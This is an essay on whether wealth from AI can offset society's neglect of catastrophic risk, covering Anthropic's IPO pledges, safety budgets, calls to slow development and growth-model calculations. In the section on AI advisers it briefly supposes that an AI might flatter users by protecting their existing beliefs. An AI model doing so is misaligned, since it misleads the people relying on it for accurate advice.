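Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund.

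The share sale gave these promises a market price and a way to be turned into cash, but charities didn't receive that cash immediately. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price could fall before then. Some donations came earlier. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched early employees' gifts at three to one and that about half its staff take part in donation matching. Other shareholders bear part of the cost. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that the company listed a large non-cash expense for giving in the figures it showed investors.

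Much of the money may go to causes other than catastrophe prevention. Anthropic has said the Public Benefit Fund might address AI's effects on the labor market, and the company will continue its safety research internally. Charities that fight poverty or help animals are also preparing for large donations. Coefficient Giving, a funder whose founders include an early Anthropic investor, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and related causes. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health and poverty programs, to $1 billion because it expects more money to become available.

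Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Shulman and Thornley's package of catastrophe prevention would cost up to $40 billion a year. AI donors could therefore pay for nearly all of it if they gave to nothing else. A tenth of their giving would cover about 9 percent of the package.

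Donors may also never give what they intend to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," though he expects a sense of extreme peril to make AI donors give more urgently. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, said that charitable money is hard to spend well. Donors can pay for protective equipment and wastewater testing, but they can't inspect foreign laboratories or sign treaties.

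The pledges look like a wealth effect. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, recalls discussing which charities do the most good with Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, when both were doctoral students with little to give. Their interest in charity came before their wealth, which made large gifts possible. But that earlier interest makes the pledges poor evidence of how other people would behave. If the same shares belonged to people without it, much less of the money might go to charity, so a society's safety could depend on the preferences of a few shareholders.

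### Public budgets and companies' own safety work

Governments have put far less money into understanding AI's dangers. Britain started what became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American equivalent in 2024. In October 2026, Britain committed another £100 million to a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million, but in credits and access to their models instead of cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The credits may help research, but they can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment, and they make the laboratory partly dependent on companies whose products it may need to criticize.

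No dependable figure exists for the share of AI companies' spending that goes to safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, and Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but readers can't check either claim against a budget. Companies would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably record the cost as safety or as product development.

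Companies may also give safety work a smaller share of their resources than they promised. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received close to that amount.

### Calls to slow down

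If wealth makes people cautious, some of those who gain most from AI might prefer it to advance more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably.

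Amodei says he made his proposal because AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, and work on preventing harm needs a chance to keep up. He had been working on AI's risks since at least 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He may have made the proposal when he did because AI seemed more dangerous to him, even if he values safety no more highly relative to money than before.

Amodei's reasoning also differs from that of the planner in *The A.I. Dilemma*, who has no way to make the AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, because developers and governments can change it by how they build and control AI. Delay is then useful to a poor society as well as a rich one, because it can reduce the risk. He wants the delay even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his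 father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

He proposes a modest slowdown and opposes a general pause. In his November plan, he calls for laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Even a 90-day wait is short compared with the 22 years between the deaths in Donora and national limits on air pollution.

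Critics see a business interest in the calls for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that binds every company could preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also objects to Amodei comparing outside monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators, because regulators can impose serious penalties.

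A sincere company would ask for a rule that binds everyone because slowing down alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival. A company that wanted to protect its position would ask for the same rule, so the request doesn't show which motive is stronger. Better evidence would be a company taking a costly step by itself, such as holding back a profitable model for months while competitors sold theirs.

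The owners' wealth also differs from wealth in the growth models, where a household can give up some growth and keep everything it already has. Much of an AI founder's fortune is in shares whose price depends on future growth, so a slowdown could reduce it immediately. Becoming richer in this way may strengthen both the wish to survive and the wish to avoid a slowdown.

The calls have not yet become law, either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some of the people with the most to gain from AI say they would accept slower progress, but they still need rivals and legislators to agree, and those groups' willingness to pay for safety may not have changed.

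## Whether wealth alone can overcome neglect

Even if AI wealth reaches the voters and legislators who decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, they may still spend too little. Lack of money is only one reason for low spending, and higher incomes do little to address most of the others.

A decision-maker with a neglect factor of k acts as if a risk were k times smaller than it is. A government with k = 10 responds to a 1 percent risk as if it were 0.1 percent. It may have underestimated the risk, or it may know the true figure and ignore nine-tenths of the harm. Spending would be equally low in both cases, but correcting the estimate would raise it only in the first.

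### Six causes of neglect

| Cause | What higher income does | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | Removes the cause, if γ is above 1 | Aid from richer countries |
| Costly safety | Makes more measures affordable, but also raises wages | Cheaper technology |
| Free-riding | Leaves each country counting only its own benefit | Treaties, shared funding |
| Short political horizons | Nothing directly | Publicity, referendums |
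| Underrated probabilities | Nothing directly | Better forecasts |
| Harm to foreigners and future people | Nothing, unless generosity grows with income | Treaties, changed values |

A poor government can judge a risk correctly and still have more urgent uses for its money, so low income isn't strictly a form of neglect. The growth models address this cause, but even here, new goods could weaken the effect of wealth. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group, Trammell gave the extreme example of pleasures so intense that people would accept a higher chance of disaster to enjoy them. He thinks new goods have not usually had such a strong effect.

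Higher income does less to make expensive safety measures affordable if wages rise too. If a laboratory inspector's pay grows as fast as everyone else's, a country that becomes ten times richer also pays ten times as much for each inspection, so one percent of its income still buys the same number of inspections.

Short political horizons alone can produce a large k. If a stockpile of protective equipment lasts 20 years, an official with a four-year term may count only a fifth of its benefit, so k is 5. Very fast growth would weaken this effect because more would happen within each term. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Shulman compared keeping fixed election dates during an AI boom to having a British prime minister who won office in 1800 still govern after the Industrial Revolution. Officials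 would face more of the danger themselves instead of leaving it to their successors, but voters would have fewer chances to replace them.

People also can't pay to prevent a danger they have never thought of. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Moynihan's argument that the idea of a human-made existential catastrophe essentially didn't exist 300 years ago. So some of today's effort to prevent one comes from learning about the danger rather than from greater wealth.

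When several causes act at once, their effects multiply. An official who counts a fifth of the benefit and believes the risk is half its true size has a k of 10.

### What a society without neglect would spend

To measure a shortfall, one needs to know how much a society should spend. Jones calculates this for AI, using a one-time risk of extinction that arrives after about ten years. Each person divides income between consumption and lowering the risk. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies:

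s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption)

Here δ is the risk that remains, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a rough answer, Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent. The value of an average American's remaining life is $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

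The full model lets η change with spending. In the baseline case, the chance of extinction is 1 percent if society spends nothing, and unlimited spending could remove half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If γ = 2 and society places no value on future generations, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

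| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

In the last row, Jones assumes a future generation as large as today's population, whose members each have twice as much life to lose as a 40-year-old. Counting them triples the value of survival. If they should count, then a society that ignores them has a k of 3.

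To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different parameters, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. But in 33.1 percent of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and the available methods did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 percent.

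Low spending on AI safety doesn't prove neglect, since a society that judged the risk correctly might spend nothing. The averages also depend on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. The baseline share would be about $4.6 trillion a year in the United States. Safety research would probably run out of qualified people and good projects long before it could use that much.

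Besides spending on safety, a society could choose not to develop transformative AI at all. The well-informed person in Growiec and Prettner's model would prefer this in some cases.

### A society that acts on a tenth of the risk

In Jones's model, society should begin spending only if:

effectiveness of spending × willingness to pay > 1

Effectiveness is the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, multiplied by the number of years available, or 0.5 × 10 = 5. Willingness to pay is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens. After ten years, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 times yearly consumption, and the removable risk is 0.5 percent, so willingness to pay is 120 × 0.005 = 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying effectiveness by willingness to pay gives 3, well above the threshold. Jones approximates effectiveness, and the exact formula raises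 the product to about 4.2.

Jones doesn't include a neglect factor, so the calculations that follow extend the model and are not results from the paper. Dividing willingness to pay by k = 10 lowers the product to 0.3, or 0.42 by the exact formula, and optimal spending falls to zero. Optimal spending is zero for any k above about 4.2.

Higher income can restart spending on catastrophe prevention. With γ = 2, doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much, so willingness to pay quadruples if the value of the future stays fixed. That assumption is reasonable because utility is already close to its ceiling. By Jones's approximation, spending restarts once income has risen by a factor of √(1 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.8. The exact formula gives about 1.5.

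The table uses the exact formula and compares a society that judges the risk correctly with one that has a k of 10.

| Income (today = 1) | Spending, k = 1 | Spending, k = 10 | Risk that remains, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 3.3% | 0.82% |
| 2.8 | 16.2% | 5.6% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 0.51% |

When income reaches 2.8 times today's level, the neglectful society spends as much money on prevention as the attentive one would spend today, and lowers the risk to the same 0.67 percent. It never spends as much as 15.8 percent of its income, but a richer society can buy the same protection with a smaller share. At ten times today's income, the neglectful society has removed nearly all the risk that money can remove.

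By these figures, wealth can make up for a large amount of neglect, but only if it arrives before the risk does. At 2 percent growth, income takes about 52 years to rise 2.8-fold, while the risk in Jones's baseline arrives after ten. Even at 10 percent growth, income would reach that level only as the risk arrived, too late to pay for ten years of safety work.

### When growth keeps adding danger

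Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner faces a harder problem, because every advance in technology A raises the hazard rate unless society gives up more consumption. Their paper doesn't include a neglect factor either, so these calculations go beyond it.

Their rule gives the fraction x of potential consumption that the planner allows. A planner with neglect factor k replaces the true level of danger in the rule, δ̄, with δ̄/k. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, and with the value of the future held at its ceiling, the rule becomes:

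x = constant × k^0.4 × A^(−0.6)

The true hazard rate is proportional to A × x², so:

δ = constant × k^0.8 × A^(−0.2)

With k = 10, the neglectful planner allows 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much consumption as an attentive one. If an attentive planner would allow 20 percent of potential consumption, the neglectful one allows 50 percent. To bring this share, x, back down to 20 percent, A^0.6 must rise 2.5-fold, so technology, A, must grow by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6.

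By then the neglectful planner makes the same proportional sacrifice as the attentive one did at the start, but the technology is also 4.6 times as dangerous. For the hazard rate to fall to the attentive planner's starting level, A^0.2 must rise by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3, which requires A to grow 10,000-fold. People would then consume only 0.2 percent of potential consumption, but still 100 times as much as they did under the attentive planner.

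| Growth of technology per year | Years to match the sacrifice (4.6-fold) | Years to match the hazard rate (10,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77 | 460 |
| 10% | 15 | 92 |
| 30% | 5 | 31 |

The attentive planner would also become more careful as technology grew. Once both planners are giving up consumption, the neglectful planner's hazard rate is 6.3 times the attentive one's at every level of technology, so greater wealth does not lower this ratio.

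In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a planner with k = 10 would wait about 95 years instead of 25 before giving up any consumption. The hazard rate would peak at about 0.7 percent a year instead of 0.18 percent, and the chance of survival would fall from 65 percent to roughly 13 percent.

If technology grew by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the neglectful planner's chance of survival would recover to about two-thirds. Most of that gain comes from spending a fifth as long at each level of danger rather than from greater caution. The gain therefore disappears if faster development itself creates enough danger, or if safeguards take a fixed number of years to build.

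### Why one answer is 3 and the other 10,000

In Jones's model, the risk stays the same size as income grows, and each dollar always buys the same amount of safety. A society therefore only has to spend a fixed sum on safety, however rich it becomes. Changing these assumptions one at a time leads to the opposite answer on whether wealth alone can overcome neglect.

| Assumptions | Growth needed to offset k = 10 | Years at 10 percent growth |
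|---|---|---|
| Jones: fixed danger, fixed price of safety, γ = 2 | 2.8-fold | 10 |
| The price of safety rises with income | 10-fold | 23 |
| Danger also rises with technology | 100-fold | 46 |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner: γ is also 1.5 instead of 2 | 10,000-fold | 92 |

If the price of safety rises as fast as income, protection depends only on the share of income spent on it, so the neglectful society has to spend the full 15.8 percent. Jones's assumption of a fixed price suits protective equipment that machines can make cheaply, while a rising price suits work that depends on scarce experts, unless AI can do that work instead.

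For Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, the growth needed is:

k^(β ÷ [(β − α) × (γ − 1)])

The exponent is 2 when γ is 2 and 4 when γ is 1.5. At γ = 1.2, it is 10, so offsetting tenfold neglect would take ten-billion-fold growth. The required growth rises without limit as γ approaches 1. Most wage studies and surveys put γ below 1, where no amount of wealth would be enough in this model.

Wealth is therefore most likely to overcome neglect when a danger has a fixed size and a known, affordable remedy, as with asteroids. Advanced AI fits this description poorly if each new system brings new dangers, although a lasting solution to the problem of controlling AI would bring it closer to Jones's assumptions.

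### What better information could change

Under the same formula, directly lowering k from 10 to 5 cuts the growth needed from 10,000-fold to 625-fold. It also lowers the hazard rate by 43 percent as soon as the planner acts on the new estimate. Without a change in k, wealth would have to grow 16-fold to achieve the same reduction.

An AI that faithfully serves its principals could have this effect without changing what they want. Suppose a president wants to win re-election and believes a pandemic is very unlikely. If a trusted AI shows that the risk is ten times higher than the president believed and that voters would blame the government, the president may pay for prevention, still to win re-election. Wealth could still help indirectly, because richer societies can afford more research into risks.

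In the second part of the interview, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that trustworthy AI advisers might have prevented much of the harm from Covid-19. He argued that preventing pandemics was worth around $100 billion a year even before the outbreak, given damage of more than $10 trillion. Early on, advisers could have warned national leaders how the outbreak could hurt them and given local officials a safe reason to report bad news. In the United States, they could have pointed out that federal health officials were delaying tests and that spending at least ten times as much on early vaccine production would pay for itself.

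Besides correcting mistaken probabilities, Shulman's advisers would change officials' incentives. Officials often avoid decisions they might be blamed for, such as buying a vaccine that turns out not to work. If everyone could see that the best available forecast had supported the purchase, an official would have some protection for making it and would look worse for ignoring the forecast. Public advice of this kind might therefore reduce the harm from politicians' short horizons.

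Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some social questions may be impossible to answer without experiments, however intelligent the adviser, and that many people might distrust an AI even if it had an excellent record. He also argued that politics is partly a contest for power. Trump, for example, wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, so the opposing party could have asked its own advisers how to delay one.

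Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, so progress must be possible. Leaders could use systems that their own allies had built or checked, and wouldn't have to persuade the whole public before acting. Sabotage works only when voters blame the wrong party. If even 5 percent of voters took accurate advice about who was responsible, they could decide elections.

These replies are plausible, but nobody has tested them on a government in a crisis. They also depend on leaders wanting accurate advice. Shulman acknowledges that people enjoy news that flatters their own side and might ask an AI to protect their existing beliefs. An AI that faithfully follows its users' requests might do so. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world, but he thinks it could also make matters much worse.

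Accurate information can also reduce spending. If the true risk were as low as in the one-third of Jones's runs where the best spending is zero, an honest adviser would recommend spending the money elsewhere. Better forecasts bring spending closer to the right level, which means raising it only where people have underestimated the danger.

### Countries that count only their own benefit

A government may know the true risk and still neglect it because most of the benefit of prevention goes to other countries. Economists describe the right amount of a public good with a rule from Paul Samuelson, which Chen and Zeckhauser apply to climate change. Countries should keep adding protection until the sum of what all of them would pay for one more unit equals its cost. With N equal countries that would each pay b for a unit that costs c, the rule is:

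N × b = c

A country acting alone stops adding to its prevention spending when b = c. It counts only 1/N of the total benefit, so its k is about N. Ten equal countries would each act as if the risk were a tenth of its true size, even with perfect forecasts.

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, applied to the whole world, the best level of spending on catastrophe prevention would be 15.8 percent of world output. But if the world were divided into equal countries that each considered only their own citizens, four countries would each spend about 0.6 percent of income, and five or more would spend nothing.

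Wealth helps considerably in this example. If all four countries became twice as rich, each would spend about 9 percent of its income on safety, while the best share for the world would be 17.6 percent. They would still free-ride, but each would have enough to lose that it would pay for some protection. This large response again depends on γ = 2, a fixed danger and a fixed price of safety.

Who becomes richer also matters. Chen and Zeckhauser found that, in their pledges for the Paris conference, larger nations promised much more climate action relative to national income. This fits the theory, because a larger nation receives a larger share of the total benefit. If AI wealth gave one country half of the world's total willingness to pay, that country's k would fall to about 2, and it might fund an asteroid defense for everyone.

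The same concentration could make pandemics harder to prevent. An outbreak can spread from whichever country is worst at detecting it, so the world's safety depends heavily on the weakest health system. According to slides from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), a more equal distribution of income increases the supply of public goods of this kind. A very rich country could still pay to strengthen the weakest systems, but every other rich country would then have a reason not to contribute.

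Malthouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* that people facing a shared problem can contribute, free-ride, or buy a private solution that excludes others, such as a remote house stocked for a pandemic. As people grow richer, more of them can afford such solutions, and those who buy them have less reason to pay for public protection.

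### Rivals who grow richer together

Free-riding leads countries to spend too little on safety, and rivalry may also lead them to spend money on creating danger. In the discussion reproduced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman applied the single-planner model to nuclear weapons. A planner acting for all of humanity would spend nothing on nuclear war, so no country would have an arsenal, but real countries have arsenals because they fear each other.

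A government in an arms race may see value in a weapon that makes everyone less safe, and a larger income lets it buy more such weapons. A neglect factor can't describe this problem, because even k = 10 only makes prevention seem less valuable.

For example, two rivals might each have an annual income of $1 trillion and spend $20 billion on weapons and $1 billion on preventing catastrophes. If their incomes rise tenfold and weapons keep the same share, each spends $200 billion on weapons. With an income elasticity of 1.5, prevention spending rises to about $32 billion. Safety is a luxury good in both countries, and spending on it has grown about 32-fold while weapons spending has grown tenfold. Yet each country has added $180 billion a year in weapons spending and only about $31 billion in prevention, so the danger could still grow.

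AI systems that do exactly what their governments want would not fix this by themselves. If two rival governments each mainly want to stay ahead of the other, their AI will design weapons faster, find weaknesses in the rival's defenses and make the military budget go further, which could raise the danger to both countries. Greater wealth would then give each government more to spend on the priorities it already has.

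AI could also make agreements easier. Shulman suggests that people may be able to inspect an AI's workings more thoroughly than a human official's motives, which could let rivals prove to each other that a system follows certain rules. AI advisers might find a deal that both sides prefer to a race. Countries would still have to allow inspections, and a government that expected to win the race might refuse.

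### What self-interested leaders stand to lose

The best reply is that leaders have selfish reasons to prevent catastrophes. They and their families could die in one, and so could the voters who keep them in office. Jones arrives at 15.8 percent without placing any value on future generations. At a value of $10 million per life, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death.

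The reply also applies to single countries. The benefits to Americans alone justify the cost of Shulman and Thornley's prevention package, so the government's failure to fund it must be at least partly due to something other than free-riding, such as underrated risks or officials who look only to the next election. Better information could correct some of this neglect even if Americans cared no more about foreigners than they do now, and higher incomes would strengthen their reasons to act.

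Self-interest promotes safety best when a country can protect itself without a rival's agreement, for example by stocking vaccines, improving indoor air or making its own laboratories safer. It works less well when safety requires holding back, because a leader who fears both a catastrophe and losing to a rival may decide that racing ahead is less dangerous.

When Wiblin asked whether people made suddenly rich by AI would demand a slower and safer transition, Shulman said that a world able to double its economy every month might sensibly choose to double it every year instead. He was reasonably hopeful that countries would avoid the fastest possible pace, but he doubted that they would restrict growth severely, because voters would want the cures that further growth could bring and the great powers would first have to agree on limits that kept any of them from gaining a decisive military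 advantage.
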